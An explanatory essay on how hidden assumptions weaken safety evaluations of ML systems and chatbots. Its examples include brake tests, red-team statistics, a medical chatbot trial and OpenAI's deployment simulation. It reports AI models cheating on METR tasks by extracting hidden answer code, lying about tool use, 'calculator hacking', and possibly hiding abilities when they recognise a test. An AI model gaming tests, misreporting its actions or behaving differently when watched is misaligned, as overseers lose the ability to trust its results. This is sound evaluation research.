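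In *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) look for arithmetic relationships that hold almost exactly throughout the training data, without examining the model. If an input breaks any of these relationships, the model's answer may be unreliable.

Their main example is a model that predicts flight delays. The training data happened to include only daytime flights, for which

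arrival time − departure time − duration ≈ 0

For daytime flights, arrival time minus departure time minus duration is close to zero. For a flight that leaves at 22:30, lasts 458 minutes and lands at 06:10 the next day, the result is −1,438 minutes, about one day below zero. The model had been trained on daytime flights, so it had learned to use the three columns interchangeably. This didn't work for overnight flights, where its average error was 80.54, compared with 18.89 on other daytime flights.

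The method finds such relationships by looking for combinations of columns that hardly vary. Arrival time alone varies widely, so a limit on it would exclude very little. The combination above stays close to zero, so values far from zero are easy to spot. The average violation (maximum 100%) was 0.02% for daytime flights and 27.68% for overnight ones.

In a sample of 1,000 mixed flights, the model made large errors on all the flights with large violations. It also made large errors on a few flights with small violations, which the method would have missed. The method can also raise false alarms, because a model may not use a relationship that the method has found. Since the method does not use the model, it produces the same envelope for every model trained on the same data.

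This independence from the model often helps when looking for undocumented assumptions, because an evaluator who has the data but no access to the model can still use the method. The result can also be easy to interpret. An engineer who sees that arrival minus departure no longer equals duration can quickly guess that some flights cross midnight, which reveals that the model was limited to daytime flights without anyone having decided it should be.

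### Limits of size, data type and explanation

Both methods suit tables of numbers. None of the networks in DeepInfer's test had more than 28 input columns or seven layers, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. DeepInfer stopped with an error when Pinconschi and colleagues gave it such images. They got it to run by skipping some layers and calculating conditions for an inner layer instead of the image. But these conditions describe the activity of neurons inside the network, so an evaluator cannot read from them what kind of photograph to avoid.

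A condition on a feature, even a readable one, does not explain why the condition holds. For a model trained on the pneumonia records, the calculation could show that asthma lowers the risk score, but not that intensive care was the reason.

The calculation also starts from an output, which can meet its postcondition and still be wrong. If the postcondition is a score of at least 0.95, the precondition describes the patients to whom the model gives such a score. No calculation on the model's weights can establish whether those patients have diabetes.

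### Searching for failures

The brake experiments that introduced the relation D, S ⊨ R come from a framework called REAL, in which Bennaceur and colleagues use failures to find false assumptions. REAL starts with a grammar, a set of rules that lists the parts of a scenario and how they can combine:

scenario = actor + environment + behaviour

The actor might be an adult or a child, the environment might be clear or foggy, and the behaviour might be crossing from the left or the right. These choices give eight scenarios, and adding distance, clothing and location gives far too many to test one by one. A program therefore generates some scenarios, runs them in a driving simulator, and scores each by whether the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes for no reason. It then builds new scenarios from those in which the car performed worst.

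The search can only combine what the grammar contains, so it will never generate a wheelchair user unless somebody adds one. Bennaceur and colleagues accept this and expect teams to extend the grammar as they learn more. The grammar also documents which road users and conditions the team considered.

Once the search finds a failure, the team varies one factor at a time to identify the cause. In the first 25 runs, the detector was unreliable for both adults and children. With weather and clothing held constant, it detected adults fairly consistently but never detected children with enough confidence to trigger braking. Tests with different clothing produced at least one late stop for a brightly dressed adult, and a failure at short distance suggested that a cluttered background could hide a person from the detector.

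The researchers sorted the failures into three groups: small pedestrians, poor contrast and poor visibility. These correspond respectively to unstated assumptions in the original design that a pedestrian fills enough of the picture, stands out from the background and is not hidden by the weather. They sorted the failures by hand, which they say would not work for much larger sets of scenarios.

### Repairing the brake

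Bennaceur and colleagues tried five repairs. The first four change the system, and the last changes the requirement and the stated domain.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the slower detector still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful stops in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
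| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Partial braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Written limits on visibility, response time and confidence, with weaker guarantees under uncertainty | A clearer statement of what the brake promises, with no change to the brake itself |

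The further training on 1,000 examples produced the best result and supports the diagnosis that the original training data contained too few children. But those examples came from the same kind of simulator as the tests, so a carmaker applying the result to real streets would have to assume that the detector responds similarly to simulated and real children.

There were also few runs. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the collision rate is about 1% to 26%. If the repeated fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, like the original, five successes out of five would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 52%.

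Braking at 30% confidence probably also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, as happened when the team earlier changed the detector and its thresholds to miss fewer children. The experiment did not compare REAL with another way of organising the work, so it cannot show that REAL finds or repairs failures better than ordinary testing would.

### Calling a failure out of scope

Narrowing the stated domain is an obvious way to cheat. The requirement has to hold only where D does, so a manufacturer can make D, S ⊨ R true by excluding from D each situation in which the car fails. If D excluded every situation, the relation would hold for any car, including one with no brakes.

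REAL's main safeguard is a separate test of whether a scenario is admissible. If θ stands for the settings of one scenario, such as a child in 50% fog, a failure counts only if

D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) = true

The rule Φ excludes scenarios that are physically implausible or outside the stated limits. It kept 50% fog in scope, even though the brake performed poorly in it. Bennaceur and colleagues also leave any change to the domain to people rather than software, and require the team to retest the system after each one.

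These safeguards help honest teams more than they restrain dishonest ones, because the same people can write Φ, see the failures and then revise the limits. Bennaceur and colleagues added visibility limits after the brake had failed, although they also retrained the detector. They say engineers should make such decisions with stakeholders, the people the system affects, but no stakeholders took part in the experiment. So the study does not show whether a pedestrians' group and a carmaker would agree on which fog conditions to exclude.

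An outside evaluator could strengthen the safeguard by asking for Φ before the tests and comparing it with facts the manufacturer does not control, such as weather records showing how often roads in the car's markets have 50% fog. If that happens several days a year, excluding it leaves D, S ⊨ R formally true but useless on those days, unless something stops people from relying on the brake in fog. Narrowing the domain is reasonable when the manufacturer can keep the car out of the excluded conditions, or when nobody would drive in them anyway.

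### What carries over to language models

Calculating preconditions does not currently work for large language models. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) say in *Lumos* that methods for verifying a network from its parameters do not scale to these models and lose too much precision. Outsiders also lack access to the parameters of the leading commercial models. The postcondition is also harder to state, because "not harmful" is a judgement about a piece of text rather than a precise requirement on a number, such as "at least 3".

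Searching through structured scenarios carries over to language models much better, because it only requires sending inputs and judging the outputs. Bennaceur and colleagues leave language models to future work, but Lumos, a programming language for specifying tests of these models, starts from a similar idea. The tester represents possible scenarios as a graph, a network of points joined by lines. In one example, the points are harmful questions, and lines join questions with similar meanings. A path through the graph becomes a conversation in which someone keeps asking about a dangerous subject in slightly different ways.

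Lumos draws scenarios at random, so its results can be used to estimate how often a model fails, with a margin of error. For example, if none of 300 randomly drawn conversations produces a harmful answer, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful conversations extends from 0 to about 1.2%. REAL's search cannot give such an estimate, because it looks for the worst cases. However, random sampling is worse at finding rare failures. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including such a conversation.

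Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test models that give driving advice from images. For right turns in the rain, Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90%. Llava sometimes advised driving ahead despite a road barrier dangerously close to the car. In a separate test, a small version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages are of limited interest now, but the method works on any model that accepts prompts.

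The percentages apply only to the scenarios in the graph and the frequencies its author gave them. For a car, an author can base those frequencies on traffic and weather records. Listing everything people might ask a chatbot is much harder, and users change their wording when a request fails. Collisions are also easier to recognise than harmful answers, so tests of language models often depend on a fallible judge model.

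Excluding a failure from the domain is also harder to defend for a chatbot than for a self-driving car. A carmaker can design a car so that it won't drive itself in fog. A chatbot's developer can state that the product is not for medical emergencies, but people in an emergency may still ask it questions.

A mathematical guarantee for a language model likewise depends on conditions that may go unstated. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states them for a model that oversees another model's responses. The guarantee holds only if the overseen model's weights, system prompt and method of choosing words, and the range and frequency of prompts, stay the same between certification and deployment. A developer can keep the first three constant by not changing the product, but has much less control over what users ask.

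## How a false assumption changes what a safety result shows

When an assumption behind a safety test turns out to be false, an evaluator can sometimes calculate how far off the result is, but in other cases cannot tell from the test data how large the error is. The calculation is simplest for a test that found no failures.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction q of its inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests without a failure is

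(1 − q)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the evaluator rules out every value of q that makes this probability less than 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the largest value left is close to

3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.03%. (A two-sided interval, like the one for the 300 Lumos conversations, has 3.7 in place of 3.)

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) lists the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, attaches to using test results to claim a limit on how often a system fails. The tests must have the same distribution as the demands on the system in operation, and they must be independent of each other. The testers must be able to detect any failure, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures. The paper's main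 example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands.

Failures in that software are easy to detect because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown. Chatbot evaluators often rely on a judge model that misses some harmful answers. If the judge detects 80% of them and misses the rest at random, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.03% / 0.8, or about 0.04%. If the judge misses every harmful answer in Welsh, a clean result provides no bound on the rate of harmful answers in Welsh.

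### When use differs from the tests

Divide the inputs into kinds, such as adults and children for a pedestrian detector. Let tᵢ be the share of the tests that are of kind i, uᵢ its share of actual use, and qᵢ the system's failure rate on it. The overall failure rate is Σ tᵢqᵢ in the tests and Σ uᵢqᵢ in use. If no kind is more than W times as common in use as in the tests, then uᵢ ≤ W × tᵢ for every kind, and so

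Σ uᵢqᵢ ≤ W × Σ tᵢqᵢ

The bound therefore grows by at most a factor of W. If children are five times as common on the road as in the tests, and no other kind of input differs in frequency by more than that, the bound after 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to at most 0.15%.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same factor and show how much a rare kind of input can matter. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, W is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. An exact calculation gives 4.0%, still about 40 times the original bound. It is this high because six passed tests cannot rule out a 39% failure rate on the rarest kind, which would mean failures on 4.0% of all demands (39% of 10.2%).

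Another 300 clean tests of the rarest kind would lower the bound to about 0.22%, reversing most of the increase caused by the false assumption. With 300 more clean tests of every kind, the original 0.1% bound holds as long as no kind's share of use exceeds its expected share by more than ten percentage points.

The factor W is no help when the tests omit a kind of input entirely, because no multiple of zero is large enough. Suppose that 10,000 clean tests match 99% of use, but the other 1% consists of wheelchair users, who appeared in none of the tests. In the worst case the detector misses all of them, and the bound becomes

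0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%

This bound is about 34 times the original, and almost all of it comes from the missing 1%. Another 90,000 clean tests of the original kind would reduce it only to about 1.003%. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 100 clean tests with wheelchair users would bring it back to about 0.03%.

The worst case is pessimistic, since a detector that recognises people on foot will probably recognise some people in wheelchairs too. But an evaluator who wants to use a lower figure needs other evidence for it. Both corrections also rely on the tests being representative within each kind. A hundred images of wheelchair users in daylight, for example, would not show how the detector performs at night.

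### Re-weighting a result that includes failures

Evaluators can also correct a test that did find failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each class of situation occurs in a system's intended domain, then re-weighting existing test results to match. Suppose an automatic brake fails in 9 of 900 dry runs (1%) and 10 of 100 wet ones (10%). Its overall failure rate is 1.9%. If 30% of driving is on wet roads, the re-weighted rate is

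0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%

The team can keep all its old tests, but the new figure depends heavily on 100 wet runs and on the estimate that 30% of driving is wet.

The people who rate a chatbot's answers may also be unrepresentative of its users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot whose users are mostly older women, while the paid raters are younger and more educated than the general population. Raters may also skip the most disturbing content. In simulations, standard methods that ignored these biases produced confidence intervals that often missed the true average rating. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not help, because the interval would shrink around the wrong value.

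Their own method combines re-weighting with a model that predicts how the missing people would have rated the answers. It gives valid results if either part is good enough, and it handled more bias than the older methods. It still relies on the stability assumption, which here means that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same answer alike in the test and in use. Re-weighting cannot correct for a change in how people judge, because it adjusts only the proportions of people and content.

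### How far 520 clean answers can shift belief

An upper bound does not show how strongly a clean result favours a safe model over a dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to get harmful answers out of a model. She compares two hypotheses: that the model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of the prompts, or to only half that fraction. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one:

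Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

After the test, a reader multiplies their earlier odds on the riskier hypothesis by Λ. If Λ is 1, the result should not change those odds. The last column of the table shows what a reader should believe after a clean result if they initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| Harm rate p in the riskier hypothesis | Chance of a clean result at that rate | Shift towards the safer hypothesis | Remaining probability of the riskier hypothesis |
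|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7-fold | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3-fold | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03-fold | 49% |

A clean result is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers on average. A model with a rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result more often than not, so the result is only weak evidence against that rate.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. A tenfold shift takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even double the odds of the safer hypothesis when the rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, and nobody has measured the rates well enough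 to say.

The necessary shift depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

### What counts as one test

These numbers also depend on the assumption that the prompts are independent. Test authors often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

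1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. At a harm rate of 1%, the shift then falls from 13.7-fold to roughly fourfold. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation.

Published results often omit the data needed for such a correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal. Each case is a prompt, so the rate is about 1.2% of prompts. Users receive individual answers, so the rate relevant to them is per answer, but readers cannot calculate it because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 answers were worse than a standard refusal.

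The unit of testing changes again when an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such attempts as a single test, but one campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, and matching that with fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold.

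To estimate the 90%, evaluators can run the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but rarely report this rate. The evaluators still have to assume that the model under test behaves like the reference model. If it instead recognises the test and hides its ability, the failed campaign is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

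### Why a larger test cannot repair the wrong prompts

None of these calculations covers prompts unlike those in the test. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to every request in Welsh and to no others, that one test prompt in a million is in Welsh, and that nearly all its users write in Welsh. The model will pass almost any test of practical size but fail almost all the time in use. Kaur uses the general form of this example to show that a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator adds an assumption about how the test prompts relate to users' prompts. The W in the earlier correction is one such assumption.

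Kaur also measured how much two popular tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means the same wording or meaning, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the method, and about 0.06 to the real messages. The tests were never meant to represent ordinary use, and this is good evidence that they do not. They might still closely resemble messages from people trying to cause harm. Kaur could not check this because she knew of no large public collection of such messages. She considers building that collection more urgent than enlarging the tests.

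### Are safety benchmarks worthless?

Kaur accepts these criticisms of safety benchmarks but disagrees with researchers who conclude that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Medicine faced a similar problem when early drug approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as proof of safety. Regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make. Kaur wants developers to do the same with benchmarks and state which claim each result supports. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, for example, its developer could report an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test.

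She supports her case with the finding that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. But both results favour the safer hypothesis. At that rate, one harmful answer in 520 favours it by a factor of nearly seven, because the riskier hypothesis predicts about five harmful answers. The comparison shows that a clean result can be informative, but it does not show that passing the test could outweigh a harmful answer that someone can reproduce, because such an answer proves that the model is capable of giving it.

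A test that is large enough to support one claim can be too small to support another. If a new model halves a harm rate of 1%, comparing it with the old model on AdvBench would detect the improvement only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's reply is a good answer to the complaint that benchmarks are too small. It is a less complete answer to the complaint that they are unrepresentative because, by her own argument, a benchmark result supports no conclusion about real use without a further assumption. Her calculations also assume the harm rates, so they show what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is. Benchmarks are still useful on this account, especially for common harms, but a developer who cites one as evidence about real users has to defend the assumption that connects the benchmark to those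 users.

### A medical chatbot with and without patients

A medical trial lets us estimate the effect of several false assumptions at once. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what they would do. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches.

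The models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the group without a chatbot did better. The chatbots made no significant difference to whether people chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divided the gap of about 61 percentage points by dropping one assumption at a time:

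| Setting | Relevant condition named | Points lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description | 95% | |
| Patients write their own single message | 83% | 12 |
| Patients and chatbot have a conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Patients give the final answer | 34% | 30 |

They call the assumptions behind the first two losses task assumptions, because an evaluator can test them with conversation data alone. A better benchmark could include patients' own words and longer conversations. The last loss comes from an outcome assumption, that patients will accept and use a correct answer. Their shorter account, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), gives the example of a chatbot that correctly identifies appendicitis and a patient who ignores the diagnosis. A benchmark that scores the chatbot's answer would count this case as a success.

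The order in which an evaluator drops the assumptions changes each one's share of the gap but not the total. In the table, 34 of the 64 successful conversations (about 53%) led to a correct final answer. If patients also kept 53% of the correct answers when doctors wrote the descriptions, letting patients decide first would reduce the success rate from 95% to about 50%. That step would account for 45 points of the gap, and the other two together for the remaining 16. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and intend the shares as a rough guide to which assumptions to test. Their statement that better benchmarks could close about half the gap therefore holds only for the order they chose.

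The numbers also depend on how the researchers count. Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, somewhat more than 64%. Using their average of about 69% would move roughly five points from the conversation step to the final one.

Patients ignoring good advice explains at most part of the last 30 points. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. A conversation counted as a success if any suggested condition was correct, but the patient then had to pick it out. A stricter benchmark could measure how often a chatbot mixes the right answer with wrong ones, but measuring what a particular patient does with the answer requires a study with people.

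Simulated patients do not seem to be an adequate substitute for human participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its success in a given scenario was unrelated to how well real people did in it.

The models date from 2024 and are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots. A more capable model might reduce all three losses by asking better questions and explaining its answers more clearly, but a higher score on complete descriptions would not show that it had. The trial also rests on an outcome assumption, because its participants were acting out a situation and were not ill or frightened.

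### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

Evaluators also make assumptions when they score a test. METR counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, and this choice modestly changed the estimated time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, METR reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

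| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment relies on a different assumption about attempts that nobody observed. Counting cheating as failure gives the model's true ability only if it could not have completed those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which is doubtful here because doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The confidence intervals reflect the limited number of tasks but not the uncertainty about which treatment is right. More runs of the same tasks would narrow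 the intervals but would not reduce that uncertainty.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

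METR was reassured that it and OpenAI had noticed the cheating, since this suggested that they would also notice something worse. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed much less cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result from such a model would be evidence of good behaviour only if the evaluators could show that their monitoring still worked.

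### Distributions of future conversations

Both the W-fold bound and re-weighting require some knowledge of what people will ask. A chatbot's developer can assign a probability to every kind of conversation and calculate a failure rate from those probabilities. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that defining such a distribution gives no reason to believe that future conversations will follow it.

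What a user writes next depends on the user's choices, the model's last answer, the design of the product and the work the user is trying to do. Past conversations record what users wrote, but not how these factors led them to write it. For example, a year of chat logs is equally compatible with people continuing to ask the same things and with a new trick for getting round refusals spreading on a forum next month. The logs also come from conversations with an earlier model, and users will reply differently to a new model that gives different answers. Replaying recorded conversations to the new model therefore cannot fully reproduce how people will respond to it.

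The same could be said of any forecast. Insurers, for example, set premiums from past accidents without knowing how people will drive next year. Mukundan and colleagues do not rule out such reasoning, and they accept that a distribution may be defensible for a narrow task with stable users, such as drafting a particular type of letter that a staff member then checks. They object to presenting a benchmark average as a guarantee when nobody has justified the link to future use. Their objection therefore has more force against a precise failure rate for a general chatbot than against a rough estimate that the developer regularly checks and revises.

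A developer can also make a claim that does not need an exact distribution. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a decision would still be justified under every credible possibility. Suppose a company accepts a failure rate of 0.5% and has a clean result from 10,000 tests. If the tests include every kind of conversation that will occur, the upper bound on the failure rate stays below 0.5% as long as no kind is more than 16 times as common in use as in the tests. If some conversations are of a kind nobody tested, but the tests match the rest of use, the untested kind can make up at most about 0.47% of the total before the bound exceeds 0.5%. The company still has to defend these limits, but that is much easier than defending a probability for every possible conversation.

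### Void, weaker or narrower

Kaur's likelihood ratio can describe how a false assumption affects a result. The result is void for a claim if it was equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so it should not change anyone's belief in the claim. It is weaker if it still supports the claim, but less than it seemed to. It is narrower if it remains good evidence for some of the inputs or conditions the claim covers but provides no evidence for the others.

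| Result | False assumption | Claim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% accuracy on randomly assigned classes | The program did not use test data to choose the inputs | The model can predict the classes | Void |
| 520 clean prompts | Every prompt is independent | The harm rate is below 1% | Weaker |
| 10,000 clean tests | Each kind of input is as common in use as in the tests | The failure rate is at most 0.03% | Weaker, with a bound up to W times higher |
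| A good score for the second Epic sepsis model | The score covers all patients with sepsis | The model ranks patients with sepsis well | Narrower, because it leaves out some who developed sepsis in the first hour |

A result can be valid evidence for one claim but not for another. The pneumonia records, for example, were good evidence about deaths under usual care but almost no evidence that asthmatics could safely stay at home. The medical chatbots' 95% result is evidence that the models could recognise a condition from a doctor's full description. An evaluator therefore has to know which claim people are using a result to support before deciding how far it is still valid.

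If 1% of use is of an untested kind, a developer can sometimes choose between claiming a weaker bound of 1.03% for all use and keeping the bound of 0.03% for a narrower claim that excludes the untested use. The narrower claim protects people only if something prevents the untested use.

These differences affect what an institution should do next. Mukundan and colleagues recommend that regulators require the institution to withdraw or reformulate a claim that has no defensible meaning. If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too weak, the institution should collect more evidence, limit the use or hold off relying on the claim. If the evidence supports only a limited use, the institution should allow only that use and build the limits into the product and staff procedures. If an important assumption turns out to be false after deployment, they recommend suspending the affected use and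 reviewing past decisions. A hospital that had sent asthmatics home because of a misleading risk score would need to contact those patients as well as correct the model.

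## Testing on recorded real use

A developer that already runs a chatbot does not have to guess what people will ask the next version, because it can sample what they asked last month. In June 2026 OpenAI published a way of doing this, which it calls Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe roughly these steps:

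1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the candidate model, which the company is considering for release, write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. Have a grader, which is a language model with written instructions, count each listed kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
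6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The developer no longer has to estimate the shares uᵢ used earlier for re-weighting, because a random sample contains each kind of message at roughly its share of actual use. The last step is also unusual, because a score on hand-picked dangerous requests does not predict how often something will happen in use, so real conversations cannot prove it wrong.

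### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Some were disallowed content, such as help with violence, and others were misaligned actions, such as lying about the result of a web search.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main results use this second set. Nobody could have adjusted these forecasts to fit the real rates, but they came too late to inform a decision about releasing GPT-5.4.

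OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
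|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast.

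Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases. This is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is about 0.88 using the forecasts and about 0.87 using GPT-5.2's earlier rates instead.

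### Comparison with simpler methods

The researchers compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had led models to misbehave. It covers only nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them disallowed content. The other was to assume that each behaviour's rate would be the same as for the previous model.

Across the three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the scores could not show a change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

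The researchers used data from earlier models to convert the Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts of actual rates. The simulation came closer than these forecasts for six of the nine behaviours in GPT-5.4, and its average score was better (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the actual rates, and they do not count this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

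The simulation was no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). The previous model's rates also had a smaller worst error, of less than a factor of six.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. These larger changes matter most to a developer, who can't predict them from old rates. But dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours will change that much, and so has to decide whether to believe the simulation when it predicts a sharp fall, as it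 did for calculator hacking.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. The users and earlier turns were then the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulation itself. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch that resembles training-serving skew and that they have since fixed.

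The automated search for new misbehaviour has had only one real success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour. The search found nothing new in real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no new type of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the search notices any type that appears at least ten times in the sample.

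### When a model recognises a test

One premise in predicting a model's behavior in use from its test results is that the model behaves no differently when it detects a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or stated suspicion that it is being tested, puts this premise in doubt. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because real users wrote the prompts for their own purposes.

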